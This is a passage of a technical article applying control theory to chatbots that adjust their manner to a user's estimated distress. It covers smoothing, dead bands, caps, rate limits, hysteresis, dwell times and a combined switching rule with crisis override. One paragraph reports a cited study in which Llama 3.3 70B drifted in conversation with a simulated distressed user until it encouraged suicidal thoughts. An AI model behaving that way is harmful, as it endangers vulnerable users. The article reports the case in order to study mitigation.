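Lowering the gain is not always safer. The second user's factor is 1.25 − 0.5k, which is below 1 only when k is above 0.5. A team that keeps lowering the gain to get rid of swings could therefore let this user escalate.

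### Smoothing

A smoothed system steers on an average that gives the newest reading a weight of α:

smoothed reading = (1 − α) × previous smoothed reading + α × new reading

steering = k × smoothed reading

With α = 1 there is no smoothing. The method used for the delayed reading, where z is the number that multiplies the intensity each turn, now gives:

z² − (a + 1 − α − αbk) z + a(1 − α) = 0

Deviations die out only if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size, which requires three things:

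- k must be above (a − 1) / b, which matters only for users who escalate by themselves.
- k must be below (2 − α)(1 + a) / (αb).
- a(1 − α) must be below 1.

For the first user, smoothing raises the upper limit on k a great deal if the reading is fresh, but much less if the reading is already a turn old:

| Weight α on the newest reading | Limit on k, fresh reading | Limit on k, reading one turn old | Shrinkage per turn, fresh reading |
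|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 3.6 | 2.0 | Depends on k |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 20.4 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 68.4 | 5.6 | 15% |

The last column holds for almost any gain below the limit, and it shows the drawback of smoothing. With k = 2.4 and no smoothing, a deviation of 4 points becomes −1.6, 0.6 and −0.3 over the next three turns. With α = 0.3, it becomes 1.8, −0.2, −1.3, −1.3, −0.8 and −0.2 over the next six. The overshoot is a little smaller but lasts several turns, which is a long time in a ten-turn conversation.

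Smoothing is also less effective against noise than it seems. With readings as noisy as PAIR's arousal estimates, the best gain without smoothing, about 0.5, gave the first user a standard deviation of 1.34 points. Adding smoothing with α = 0.3 raised that to 1.43. If the errors and disturbances follow bell curves, no way of combining past readings can bring the standard deviation below about 1.34, because the system's latest correction has already used the information in the earlier readings.

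Smoothing does make the assistant steadier. In the same example, the typical turn-to-turn change in steering drops from 1.7 units to 0.4. The model has no term for users' annoyance at an assistant whose tone keeps changing, so smoothing may be more valuable with real users than it is in the model.

The third condition causes trouble with the second user. The product of the two solutions for z is a(1 − α), and k does not appear in it. If the product is 1 or more, at least one solution is too large whatever the gain. With a = 1.25, this happens whenever α is 0.2 or less. At α = 0.2 and k = 1.5, a user who starts 2 points too heated goes through this sequence:

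2, 2.2, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5, −1.1, −1.7, −2.0

The user keeps swinging between about 2.2 and −2.2, once every 20 turns, although a ten-turn log would look like a slow but successful calming that went too far. With a smaller α the swings grow. An α of 0.3 is stable but shrinks the swings by only about 6% a turn. Heavy smoothing therefore suits only users who calm down by themselves, and a designer has to know the value of a before choosing α.

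### Inertia is not smoothing

Subaharan's mood rule looks like smoothing but behaves differently. Smoothing moves the mood a fixed share of the way towards the latest sentiment score. The inertial rule also remembers how fast the mood was moving:

new speed = μ × old speed + (1 − μ) × (score − mood)

new mood = mood + new speed

Here μ is the inertia. If the score changes once and then stays constant, a smoothed mood approaches the new level without overshooting it. An inertial mood overshoots it by about 48% of the change when μ = 0.8 and about 70% when μ = 0.95.

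Recovery occurred in 5 of 5 runs at μ = 0.8 and 0 of 5 at μ = 0.95, which Subaharan interprets as a trade-off between stability and responsiveness. These results are good evidence against high inertia in short conversations, but they provide little evidence about smoothing. The condition without inertia also recovered in all five runs, but it used a smoothing weight of 1, so its mood was just the previous turn's score.

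The comparison with a chatbot that had no lasting mood is also weak. The paper counts this baseline as recovering in none of its five runs, but the baseline's score stayed near zero and never clearly fell, so it had little to recover from. The conditions with a lasting mood also fed that mood back into the prompt, which could explain the difference without any smoothing or inertia. The close agreement between runs shows mainly that the same script and rule give the same result.

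### Dead band

A dead band tells the system to ignore small deviations:

steering = 0 if the reading is within w points of the target, otherwise k × reading

It keeps the assistant from steering a user who is close to the target, and it adds no delay. But it can leave a deviation of up to w points uncorrected, or more if the reading is wrong.

The band's width should match the noise in the readings. If reading errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a band of 1 point either side still triggers steering on 62% of turns for a user who is exactly on target. Widening the band to 4 points either side cuts this to about 5%, but on most turns the system then fails to steer users who are 3 points too heated.

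The sudden start of steering at the edge of the band can also make it switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose w = 2, k = 0.8 and failing software adds 1 point per turn. With steering on, the first user's intensity would settle at 1.7. That is inside the band, so the steering turns off and the intensity rises out of the band again. The intensity keeps moving between about 1.8 and 2.6, and the steering turns on or off every turn or two. Steering only against the part of the reading beyond the band, k × (reading − w) for a heated user, removes the sudden start, but the user then settles at 3 points.

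For the second user, a dead band prevents the intensity from settling on the target. With w = 1 and k = 1.5, any small deviation grows until it leaves the band, and then one turn of steering pushes it back in. The intensity keeps cycling between about 0.6 and 1.2, which may be harmless if the band is narrow.

### A cap on total strength

A cap keeps steering strength between −M and M, whatever the reading. This limits the harm a false reading can do and prevents steering strong enough to spoil the reply.

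Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, capped steering strength for that second reason. They steered models that control robot arms, and kept the strength between 0 and 20 because stronger steering degraded the task. Strong steering at a fixed setting cut task success to as low as 1.8%, while a controller that adjusted the strength kept success close to the unsteered level of about 71%. Their loop ran through the robot's movements and involved no user, but a team can choose M for a chatbot in the same way, by raising the strength until the replies deteriorate and setting M below that point.

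The cap also limits how much trouble the system can handle. At full strength, the next intensity is a × intensity − bM. For the second user this is an improvement only below a certain level:

intensity < bM / (a − 1)

With M = 2, that level is 4 points. At 3.9 a user slowly recovers, but at 4.1 they escalate despite full steering. The first user never escalates without limit, but if failing software adds 3 points per turn, they settle 10 points above the target with M = 2, compared with 5 without a cap.

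When a user reacts against steering, a cap stops the escalation at a fixed distance from the target. The reacting user from the section on escalation (a = 0.8, b = −0.15, k = 2.4) settles 1.5 points above the target if the cap M is 2, and 6 points above it if M is 8. A low cap is therefore useful when a team does not yet know how many of its users react this way.

### Rate limit

A rate limit lets steering change by at most R units per turn. It prevents sudden changes of manner and has little downside for users who calm down by themselves. With k = 0.8 and R = 0.5, the first user goes from 4 points to 3.0, 1.9, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2, compared with 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without the limit.

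The same limit can destabilise a loop that was stable without it. Take the second user, with k = 1.5 and a starting intensity of 2. The closed-loop factor is 0.5, so without a limit the intensity halves every turn. With R = 0.5, this happens instead:

| Turns after the start | Intensity | Steering requested | Steering applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
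| 9 | −1.9 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| 12 | −3.0 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| 17 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| 22 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The steering takes five turns to build up and then falls too slowly. Six turns after the start, the user needs almost no cooling but still gets 1.5 units. Negative steering, which makes the replies livelier, arrives late for the same reason, and each swing is larger than the last.

Aircraft have a similar fault, called pilot-induced oscillation. If the pilot moves the stick faster than a control surface such as the elevator can follow, the aircraft seems slow to respond and the pilot pulls harder. When the nose comes up, the surface still lags behind the stick, so the next correction is late as well. Easing off the stick often ends the swings, because many aircraft settle by themselves. The equivalent in a conversation is to stop steering, which works for the first user but not for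 the second.

Whether the swings grow depends on the size of the disturbance as well as the limit. With R = 0.5, the second user settles when their starting intensity is 1, and with R = 1 they settle when it is 2. A test that uses only small disturbances will therefore miss the fault.

One remedy is to limit increases in strength but let the steering drop back at once. With R = 0.5 and a start of 2, the second user's intensity then runs:

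2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.1, 1.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2

Under this rule the swings disappear, but the assistant's manner can now change abruptly when the steering eases off. The steering also still builds up too slowly for anyone who is very upset. If the second user's distress starts at any intensity above 5, it still keeps growing because the steering can't catch up.

### Smoothing and a rate limit on logged chats

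Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, compared several of these tools on a chatbot that imitates the user's writing style. The system scores each message on eight features, including informality, sentiment and sentence length, and then tells the model what style to use. The messages came from a study in which 162 people each chatted with a companion bot for ten minutes.

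Each policy gets a synchrony score for how well the bot's style matches the user's and a stability score for how well it matches the bot's own previous style. A tone flip is a turn on which the bot's tone changes between formal, neutral and informal.

| Policy | Synchrony | Stability | Turns with a tone flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's style exactly | 1.000 | 0.542 | 25.4% |
| Dead band | 0.997 | 0.545 | Not tabulated |
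| Smoothing plus rate limit | 0.829 | 0.878 | 9.2% |
| The same, reusing the earlier style when a message repeats | Not tabulated | Not tabulated | 7.0% |
| Never adapt | 0.079 | 1.000 | 0% |

Smoothing and a rate limit together raised stability by 62% and lowered synchrony by 17%. Brandt also tested each alone, and a version that pulls the style back if it strays too far from the bot's usual persona. The main results tables give figures only for the combination, so they don't show how much smoothing and the rate limit each contributed.

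The dead band was almost useless because its setting of 0.1 was far too narrow. Brandt standardised the eight numbers on the replies of a non-adapting bot, so two of those replies picked at random typically lie about 4 units apart, and hardly any pair of messages differs by less than 0.1. A wider band might have done much better.

The 17% loss of synchrony probably understates how much less the bot adapted. Both scores are cosine similarities, which compare the direction of two styles and ignore their strength. The simulated bot starts from its average style, which the standardisation places at zero. Its first step is at most 0.25 units long, but it points exactly towards the user's style, so it gets a perfect synchrony score even if the user's style is 4 units away. Starting at zero also makes the 0.079 for the bot that never adapts hard to interpret, because a point at zero has no direction.

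The gains were also smaller when a language model wrote the replies. In the main simulation, the bot's style matched the policy's instructions exactly, and stability rose by 0.336. When Brandt replayed 25 conversations with language models writing the replies, stability rose by 0.131 with GPT-4.1 nano and 0.163 with Claude Sonnet 4. A model's wording still varies when the policy's instructions are steady.

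In a separate test, Brandt measured how well the user's recent messages predicted the style of the next one. The latest message alone did best, with a similarity of 0.645, compared with 0.597 for a window of eight messages. So for smoothing in short, casual chats, a long average predicts the user's style slightly less well and also adapts more slowly.

The study gives reasonable evidence that smoothing and a rate limit make an assistant's manner steadier. It can't show that they stabilize the feedback loop, because the users' messages were fixed in advance.

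### A running total that can forget

Integral action removes the offset that a lasting disturbance leaves behind:

steering = k × reading + kᵢ × running total

With k = 0.8, kᵢ = 0.2 and failing software that adds 1 point per turn, the first user eventually returns to the target instead of settling 1.7 points above it. Eight turns after the software first raises the intensity, the user is still about 0.4 points above the target, so integral action helps mostly in long conversations.

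Its main danger is the windup described in the section on lock-in. A designer can prevent this by not adding a reading if doing so would push the requested steering beyond the cap. Another option is a leak, which makes the total lose a share of its value every turn. The table applies both to the failing-software example from that section:

| Rule | Lowest intensity after the fix | Offset if software keeps adding 1 point per turn |
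|---|---|---|
| No running total | Never below target | 1.7 |
| Unprotected running total | −3.3 | 0 |
| No adding beyond the cap | −0.5 | 0 |
| Leak of 20% per turn | −1.3 | 0.9 |

Refusing to add beyond the cap works best here, but it can't bring the total back down for a score that can't fall below its target, such as distress with a target of zero. A leak of 20% per turn protects better for such a score because it halves the total in about three calm turns, although it leaves part of the offset in place.

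### Controllers that work inside a reply

Some of these tools already operate within language models, in the faster loops that leave out the user.

CLABS, the token controller of Eshraghi and colleagues, combines proportional steering with a leaky total. For each token, it calculates a probability from the current shortfall from the intended behaviour and the shortfall's recent average, then applies a push of fixed strength with that probability.

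In the symbols used here, with β as the weight on the newest shortfall and kᵢ as the gain on the recent average, their proof guarantees stability under two conditions:

0 ≤ a − bk < 1

b × kᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a − bk) / β

The first condition is the cautious gain rule from above, which prevents the proportional part from overshooting by itself. If k is zero, the system steers on the average alone, and the second condition becomes the smoothing limit. The conditions guarantee stability, but some settings outside them are also stable.

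The proof also gives the remaining offset, which for a lasting disturbance is:

offset = disturbance / (1 − a + b(k + kᵢ))

A larger kᵢ makes the offset smaller, but the stability limit on kᵢ means that it never reaches zero. (A 20% leak with a gain of 0.2 on the total equals a gain of 1 on the average, which gives the 0.9 in the table.)

In a test on a small model, with half the tokens steered, random timing reduced a toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the recent average reduced it by 0.15, using only the current shortfall by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03, so adding the recent average to the current shortfall helped only slightly, if at all. In a separate test, choosing the tokens carefully did protect the writing. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, rose from 23.0 to 41.2 when every token was steered, but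 only to 23.9 when CLABS chose half of them.

The proof assumes that persistence is below 1 and that the probability never reaches 0 or 1. It therefore does not cover a user who escalates on their own or a controller that has hit its cap, the cases where the turn-level loop is most dangerous. Its parameters a and b also describe how text responds to a push, so a stable setting for CLABS does not show how to set k between turns.

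Nguyen applies the same ideas from one layer of the model to the next. Many common steering methods amount to proportional control, so they leave a lasting error. Adding a term based on the running total of the error removed most of this lasting error in the tests but caused a large overshoot. A third term, which responds to the change in the error since the previous layer, reduced the overshoot. On Gemma 2 2B, the full controller cut toxic output from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the best proportional version.

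The error in this controller is the average difference between two sets of training prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. The feedback shapes the steering directions before anyone uses the model, and the system applies those directions to new conversations. The system does not correct itself when a particular reply or user goes off course.

The third term is also a poor choice for mood readings. If the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which would hide most real changes from one turn to the next. Babu and colleagues chose low gains for their robot controller partly because noise strongly affects this term.

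Activation capping applies a dead band and a limit to the model's own state. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations when it behaved as an ordinary assistant with its activations when it played hundreds of other characters. The average difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and the model's position along it shows how far it has moved from its usual persona. Capping leaves the activations unchanged while they stay within their normal range along this axis and holds them at the edge of the range when they would go beyond it.

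Conversations with emotionally vulnerable people were among those that most reliably moved the models away from the assistant persona. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without degrading the models' capabilities.

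Capping can therefore weaken spirals in which an assistant follows a user into a mood or belief. But it has no target for the user's state and doesn't measure it, so it can't detect that someone is getting worse. It also wouldn't have helped the man with the spreadsheet, since a gentle, careful reply could fall well within the normal range.

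## Damping switches between separate modes

A system with modes has no gain to turn down, so the designer has to change the rule that decides when to switch. Hysteresis is the usual first step. In the two-mode example, the score moves halfway towards 6 on each turn of normal mode and halfway towards 2 on each turn of careful mode, and a single threshold at 4 flipped the mode on every turn. Suppose the system now enters careful mode at a score of 5 or higher and leaves it only below 3:

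| Turn | Score | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Normal |
| 2 | 4.5 | Normal |
| 3 | 5.25 | Careful |
| 4 | 3.63 | Careful |
| 5 | 2.81 | Normal |
| 6 | 4.41 | Normal |
| 7 | 5.20 | Careful |

The mode now switches every second turn, half as often as before. Switching continues because each mode still moves the score past the threshold that starts the other. The score also swings more widely, eventually ranging from 2.8 to 5.2, compared with 3.3 to 4.7 under the single threshold.

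The cycle continues with any entry threshold below 6 and any exit threshold above 2. With entry at 5.9 and exit at 2.1, each mode lasts six turns, so a ten-turn conversation would contain only one or two switches and would look stable in the log. As with a single threshold, an entry threshold of 7 stops the cycle only because careful mode never starts, and an exit threshold of 1 stops it only because careful mode never ends.

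An intermediate mode can end the cycle without either drawback. Suppose the system has a third mode that moves the score halfway towards 4 each turn, and uses it whenever the score is at least 3 and below 5. From 5.25, one turn of careful mode brings the score to 3.63. The system then switches to the intermediate mode, and the score goes to 3.81, 3.91 and 3.95 with no further switches. This works because the score settles at 4, which is inside the range where the system uses the intermediate mode. For another user, the same replies might move the score towards 5.5, and the system would then cycle between the intermediate and careful modes. A designer can check any set of modes by estimating where the score would settle in each mode and whether the rule would keep that mode on there.

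### Setting the gap from detector noise

Hysteresis is much better at stopping flips caused by noise. The earlier user's true score stays at 3.5 in both modes, and the detector's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. With a single threshold at 4, the mode changes on 43% of turns. With entry at 5 and exit at 3, it changes on only 11% of turns, because a reading triggers entry 7% of the time in normal mode and exit 31% of the time in careful mode.

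The right gap depends on the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from turn to turn, the user most exposed to false switches is the one whose true score lies midway between the thresholds. For that user, the chance of a switch on any turn is the chance that an error exceeds half the gap:

| Gap between thresholds, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of a false switch per turn | Ten-turn conversations with at least one |
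|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 16% | 79% |
| 3 | 7% | 46% |
| 4 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5% |

To use the table, a team scores several rewordings of the same message, repeats this for a few hundred messages and calculates the standard deviation within each set. With an error of 1 point and a tolerance of 2% per turn, the gap needs to be 4 points. An error of 2 points, roughly that of PAIR's arousal estimates, would need a gap of 8 points. That would leave almost no usable scale, so the team would need a better detector or a different rule.

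The errors may not follow a bell curve, especially if a language model produces the score. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model that set numerical weights for a satellite scheduler. One weight jumped between about 0.005 and 0.50, and the scheduler switched 9 or 10 times per run, compared with 5 or 6 when a small neural network set the weights. The paper attributes the jumps to random sampling, even though the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, was only 0.1. A standard deviation is a poor guide to errors like these, so it is safer to make the gap at least as wide as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the measured errors. This keeps false switches to about 5% per turn for the most exposed user.

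Once the team knows the gap, it should set the exit threshold first. This threshold must be well above the level at which calm users settle in careful mode, or the mode will lock in. The entry threshold is the exit threshold plus the gap, so a wider gap raises it. With an error of 1 point, a user at 5.5 will exceed an entry threshold of 5 on 69% of readings, but a threshold of 7 on only 7%. A wider gap therefore reduces false switches but delays help for moderately upset users.

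A wide gap doesn't correct a consistent error. If the detector always classifies a user's sarcasm as distress, a wide gap will make the system switch less, but the system may spend the conversation in the wrong mode.

### Confirmation and minimum dwell time

Under a confirmation rule, the system switches modes only after several readings in a row call for it. Requiring two consecutive readings of 5 or higher would have kept the assistant working on the spreadsheet formula after the first false score of 7, and the man would not have received the soothing reply he complained about. When errors are independent, the rule greatly reduces false switches. For the user at 3.5, the average wait before a false entry rises from 15 turns to about 240. The rule does little for the detector that misreads sarcasm, because the second reading repeats the first mistake.

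Confirmation is also more reliable for entering careful mode than for leaving it. The assistant is still writing normally before it enters, so careful mode hasn't influenced the second reading. By the time the assistant might leave, the user is replying to careful messages, and the detector may be scoring those messages too.

With a minimum dwell time, the system instead switches modes on the first reading that calls for it, then stays in the new mode for a fixed number of turns. The table compares the rules for the cycling user with exact readings and the steady user at 3.5 with noisy readings. The dwell time in the table applies to both modes.

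| Rule | Cycling user: turns between switches | Cycling user: range of score | Steady user: turns with a switch | Steady user: turns in careful mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 4 | 1 | 3.3 to 4.7 | 43% | 31% |
| One threshold at 4, minimum dwell of 3 turns | 3 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 23% | 40% |
| Entry at 5, exit at 3 | 2 | 2.8 to 5.2 | 11% | 18% |
| Entry at 5, exit at 3, two readings in a row | 3 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 0.8% | 5% |

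The minimum dwell time halves the number of switches for the steady user but increases the time that user spends in careful mode by mistake, because it prolongs every false alarm. For the cycling user, longer stays make the swings larger, since each mode has more time to pull the score towards its own level. None of the four rules stops the cycle. Hysteresis and confirmation remove most flips caused by noise, but they only slow a cycle that the modes produce.

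An average dwell time is more flexible. It limits the number of switches over any stretch of the conversation:

switches in T turns ≤ reserve + T / average dwell time

*Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains that a system can use up its reserve of switches in quick succession, but after that it gets only one switch per dwell period. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on turn three and reads correctly on turn four. With a fixed dwell time of four turns, the assistant stays careful until turn seven. With an average dwell time of four turns and a reserve of two switches, it can return to normal on turn four. If the alarms continue, the reserve runs out and switching slows.

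### What the switching theorems prove

Dwell time comes from a problem in control theory that is more serious than flickering. *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks* (Baumann, Mager and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system can become unstable by switching between modes that are each stable. If every mode pulls the state towards the same target, this can happen only when the state has at least two quantities, because a single number would get closer to the target each turn whichever mode was on.

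Suppose an invented user has a level of distress and a level of annoyance with the assistant, both with a target of zero. Each halves on every turn. In careful mode, every point of distress also adds a point of annoyance to the next turn, because the user wants a solution and gets sympathy. In normal mode, every point of annoyance adds a point of distress, because the replies seem curt. Either mode alone eventually brings both quantities to zero. If the system alternates between them every turn, starting with careful mode, a user with 4 points of distress and no annoyance goes through this sequence:

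- Distress: 4, 2, 5, 2.5, 7.3, 3.6, 10.6
- Annoyance: 0, 4, 2, 6, 3, 8.8, 4.4

Each mode turns the quantity it handles well into the one the other mode handles badly. With two turns in each mode, the levels still grow, by about 12% every four turns. With three turns in each mode, distress falls from 4 to 2.3 after six turns and to 1.4 after twelve. This user settles with any minimum dwell time of three turns or more.

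Hespanha and Morse proved a general version of this result in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999). For a suitable family of linear modes that are all stable, some finite average dwell time guarantees that the state shrinks exponentially to zero, whatever the size of the reserve. The proof gives each mode its own measure of how far the state is from rest. Each measure shrinks while its mode is on, but switching modes also switches measures, and the measured distance can then jump up by a limited factor. If switches are rare enough, the shrinking outweighs the jumps.

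A dwell time that guarantees stability when enforced as a minimum may not guarantee it when enforced only as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample. A team that replaces a fixed timer with a reserve therefore has to test the new rule separately.

The theorem depends on two assumptions that conversations can easily break. One is that all modes share a resting point. The modes in the table at the start of this section settle at 6 and 2, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their score stays between 2 and 6, so it isn't unstable in the theorem's sense. The problem is that it never stops moving between two levels, and a longer dwell time makes the swings larger.

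The other assumption is that every mode is stable by itself. Careful mode isn't stable for a user who reacts against it. If their distress grows by 20% on each careful turn, it roughly doubles during a minimum dwell time of four turns, before the system can switch modes. Hespanha and Morse mention a related danger in nonlinear systems, where the state can go to infinity before a fixed dwell time ends.

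Later theory relaxes this assumption. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) covers families that include unstable modes, and even allows a system to spend most of its time in them. With a single quantity, this is possible because the shrinking can outweigh the growth. A deviation that grows 20% on each of three turns and halves on the fourth ends up 14% smaller than it started. But a designer has to know which mode is unstable, and in a conversation that differs from user to user.

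Hespanha and Morse also studied hysteresis, in a system where a supervisor compares several candidate controllers and changes to a better one only when the current controller's error score exceeds the lowest score by a set percentage. Earlier proofs had relied on the switching eventually stopping, which they say hardly ever happens with noise and disturbances. They showed that the switching is slow on average. Their bound guarantees an average time between switches that grows with the percentage and halves when the number of candidates doubles. By analogy, a chatbot with six modes probably needs wider margins between them than one with two.

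### Applications to AI agents

Several papers from 2026 carry these ideas over to AI agents. The most detailed is by Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, who analyse an agent that can choose between controllers while a physical system is running. Their condition for stability with a delay is:

average dwell time > ln(ν) / (γ − β × delay)

Here γ is the rate at which the deviation shrinks within a mode, ν is the largest jump in its measure at a switch, and β is the sensitivity to delay. In the paper's simulated example, ν = 2.2, γ = 0.609 and β = 2.5, with time in seconds. Without a delay, the required dwell time is 1.3 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises it to about 2.2 seconds. If the delay exceeds about 0.24 seconds, the condition can't guarantee stability at any dwell time. The simulations roughly matched the delay-free figure, although the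 paper gives the observed boundary as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another.

A system that reacts to old readings should probably switch less often in conversations too. The result's numbers don't transfer, because they describe two small simulated systems with modes that are stable by design. Eslami and Yu also set the ambiguity of language to zero and leave it for later work, so their result doesn't cover failures such as a chatbot misreading "This is killing me."

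They also show that hysteresis can guarantee a minimum time between switches. The score has to cross the whole gap between the thresholds before the mode can change back, so the time is at least the width of the gap divided by the score's maximum rate of change. This works for a temperature, which moves gradually, but a distress score can jump from 0 to 10 between two messages. A gap of 2 points then guarantees only a fifth of a turn, so the mode can still switch every turn. A dialogue system that needs a minimum time between switches therefore has to count turns.

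*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) covers a controller that must learn how each mode behaves. Its proof still requires every mode to be stable, although stability can be established from the data with high probability. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies Hespanha and Morse's ideas to agents that run company IT systems and warns that an overly long reaction delay can itself cause oscillation. The book is a conceptual proposal without experiments.

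Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, use separate thresholds for handing part of a research task to a specialised agent and for taking it back, because a noisy estimate near a single threshold would make the system switch back and forth. They also compare the resources needed to set up the specialist with the resources it would save. If setup uses F and each later step saves at least δ, the switch is sure to produce a net saving only if more than F / δ steps remain. If the switch would be worthwhile at some plausible savings but not at others, the system collects more evidence first. By the same reasoning, if changing a chatbot's manner causes the user some confusion, the change is harder to justify when only one reply remains. Wong and colleagues tested their system on research and computing tasks.

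None of these papers tested dialogue with a person. They give reasons to prefer two thresholds and slow switching, but they can't supply the threshold values or switching speed for a chatbot.

### Fewer switches in task routing

Some evidence comes from systems that change language models between turns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MTRouter*, trained a router to choose one of six models at each step of a long task. One test was ScienceWorld, a text-based environment in which an agent carries out school science experiments. MTRouter typically switched models about 5 times in its successful runs, while an earlier router, Router-R1, switched about 20 times in its own. MTRouter also scored higher on average (53.8 against 42.1) at less than half the total cost.

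The two routers differed most after an error, when MTRouter kept the same model 90.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for Router-R1. MTRouter's next step was also more likely to be free of errors. Switching after every bad signal was apparently a poor strategy.

This comparison of two routers' successes can't show that fewer switches caused them. The routers also learned in different ways, and MTRouter has no hysteresis or dwell time. It picks the model with the best predicted outcome on every turn, and its steadiness comes from what it learned. Using GPT-5 throughout scored 48.4, so never switching was not the best policy either. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that is more useful for designers, in which the router saw only the current turn. Its score fell to 44.6, which suggests that routing decisions benefit from the history of the conversation.

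This evidence is about completing tasks, not about emotional state. An invalid command in ScienceWorld is a clear error, whereas a high distress score may be a misreading. ScienceWorld also has no user who might be bothered by a change in the assistant's manner. In both settings, though, switching models can make the reply slower and more expensive, because the new model can't use the previous model's cached work and may have to process the whole conversation again.

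### Fast entry and slow return

All the damping rules described so far delay a switch, and for some messages any delay is unacceptable. Suppose a system with a three-turn dwell time returns to normal mode on turn five, and on turn six the user discloses a plan to kill themselves. If the timer applies to both modes, the user gets two ordinary replies before the system can respond to the danger. A confirmation rule is just as bad, because a user who discloses a risk once and then changes the subject never triggers the switch.

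An explicit sign of serious risk should therefore bypass every timer, counter and reserve. The system can return to normal more slowly, because an unnecessarily careful reply usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems*, uses a partly asymmetric rule to prevent rare breakdowns in simulated networks. Either of two warning indicators can trigger a protective mode, but both must be low before the system leaves it. A chatbot could similarly enter a careful mode on either a high score or a worrying phrase, and leave only when neither is present. However, Herrera-Marín's rule also keeps the system in each mode for a minimum time, which can delay entering the protective mode as well as leaving it. A system for people in crisis should not copy the delay on entry.

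Switching theory allows such asymmetry. *Stability Analysis for Switched Systems with Sequence-based Average Dwell Time* (2018) builds on earlier work that gives each mode its own average dwell time, and also accounts for the order of the modes. Within this framework, a designer can therefore set no minimum for normal mode and three turns for careful mode, but still needs to check the assumptions about the modes.

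The drawback of asymmetry is that it can increase the time users spend in careful mode. With a single threshold, the steady user at 3.5 spends 52% of their turns in careful mode when the three-turn minimum applies only to that mode, compared with 40% when it applies to both modes. This is a reason to reserve instant entry for explicit statements of risk and to require confirmation for ordinary distress scores.

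### Review, notice and override

A slow return can become lock-in if the exit condition can't be met. A timed review guards against this. After a set number of turns, the system scores the user's recent messages again, leaving out the assistant's own words and the message that started the mode. In the contaminated-reading example, the review would score the calm user at 2 instead of 4.5 and end the mode. If the message that started the mode was an explicit disclosure, the review should include it, and asking the user about safety is then better than letting the mode expire automatically. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, so the reviews can't be too frequent.

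The system can also show the user which mode is on, as Anthropic does when it changes models. A notice explains an otherwise puzzling change of tone and lets the user correct a mistake. But "You seem distressed" may anger someone who isn't, and a system that switches often would produce a stream of notices. Wording such as "I'm answering more cautiously because of your last message" makes no claim about the user's feelings.

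An override lets the user return the system to its normal manner. It is the quickest way to end a false alarm, and the team can treat each use as a sign that the detector may have been wrong. But a person who wants to hide a real risk can use it too, so it should change the tone without removing access to crisis help or stopping the system from responding to a new disclosure. The override also has to last, because if the next two high readings can undo it, the user will have to argue with the system again.

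### A combined rule

The rule below combines these elements for a detector with an error of about 1 point. It uses three levels of caution and moves one level at a time, except in an emergency. All the numbers are illustrative.

```
levels: 0 = normal, 1 = intermediate, 2 = careful
start:  level = 0, urgent = no, user_choice = no
        turns = 0, high = 0, low = 0

on each user message:
    turns = turns + 1
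    reading = score of the user's words only
    high = high + 1 if reading >= 5, otherwise 0
    low  = low + 1  if reading < 3,  otherwise 0

    if the message states a serious risk:
        urgent = yes, level = 2, user_choice = no, reset
    else if urgent:
        if turns >= 3 and a safety check is clear:
            urgent = no, reset
    else if the user asks for another level:
        level = that level, user_choice = yes, reset
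    else if user_choice:
        keep the level
    else if high >= 2 and level < 2:
        level = level + 1, reset
    else if low >= 2 and turns >= 3 and level > 0:
        level = level - 1, reset
    else if turns >= 6 and level > 0:
        review the level, lower it by 1 if no longer needed, reset

reset: turns = 0, high = 0, low = 0
       show a notice if the level or urgent status changed
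```

While "urgent" is on, the assistant gives the fixed safety response and asks about the user's safety. After "urgent" turns off, the assistant stays at the careful level for at least three more replies unless the user chooses otherwise.

In normal mode, the score of the user from the two-mode example rises from 3 to 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. The second reading above 5 moves the system to the intermediate level, where it stays as the score falls through 4.81, 4.41 and 4.20 towards 4. With errors of 1 point, noise would move the system out of the intermediate level about once every 23 turns, compared with once every three turns if a single reading were enough to trigger a switch.

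The man with the spreadsheet stays in normal mode if his next message after the false score of 7 gets a score below 5. When a user discloses a serious risk, the assistant gives the safety response at once and, without an override, takes at least nine replies to return to its normal manner. A false alarm from the risk detector can therefore affect nearly all of a ten-turn conversation, so the team should measure that detector's errors separately from those of the distress score.

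The thresholds also have to change with the detector. If its errors are 2 points instead of 1, a user whose true score stays at 3.5 will get two false readings in a row of 5 or higher after an average of about 24 turns instead of 240.

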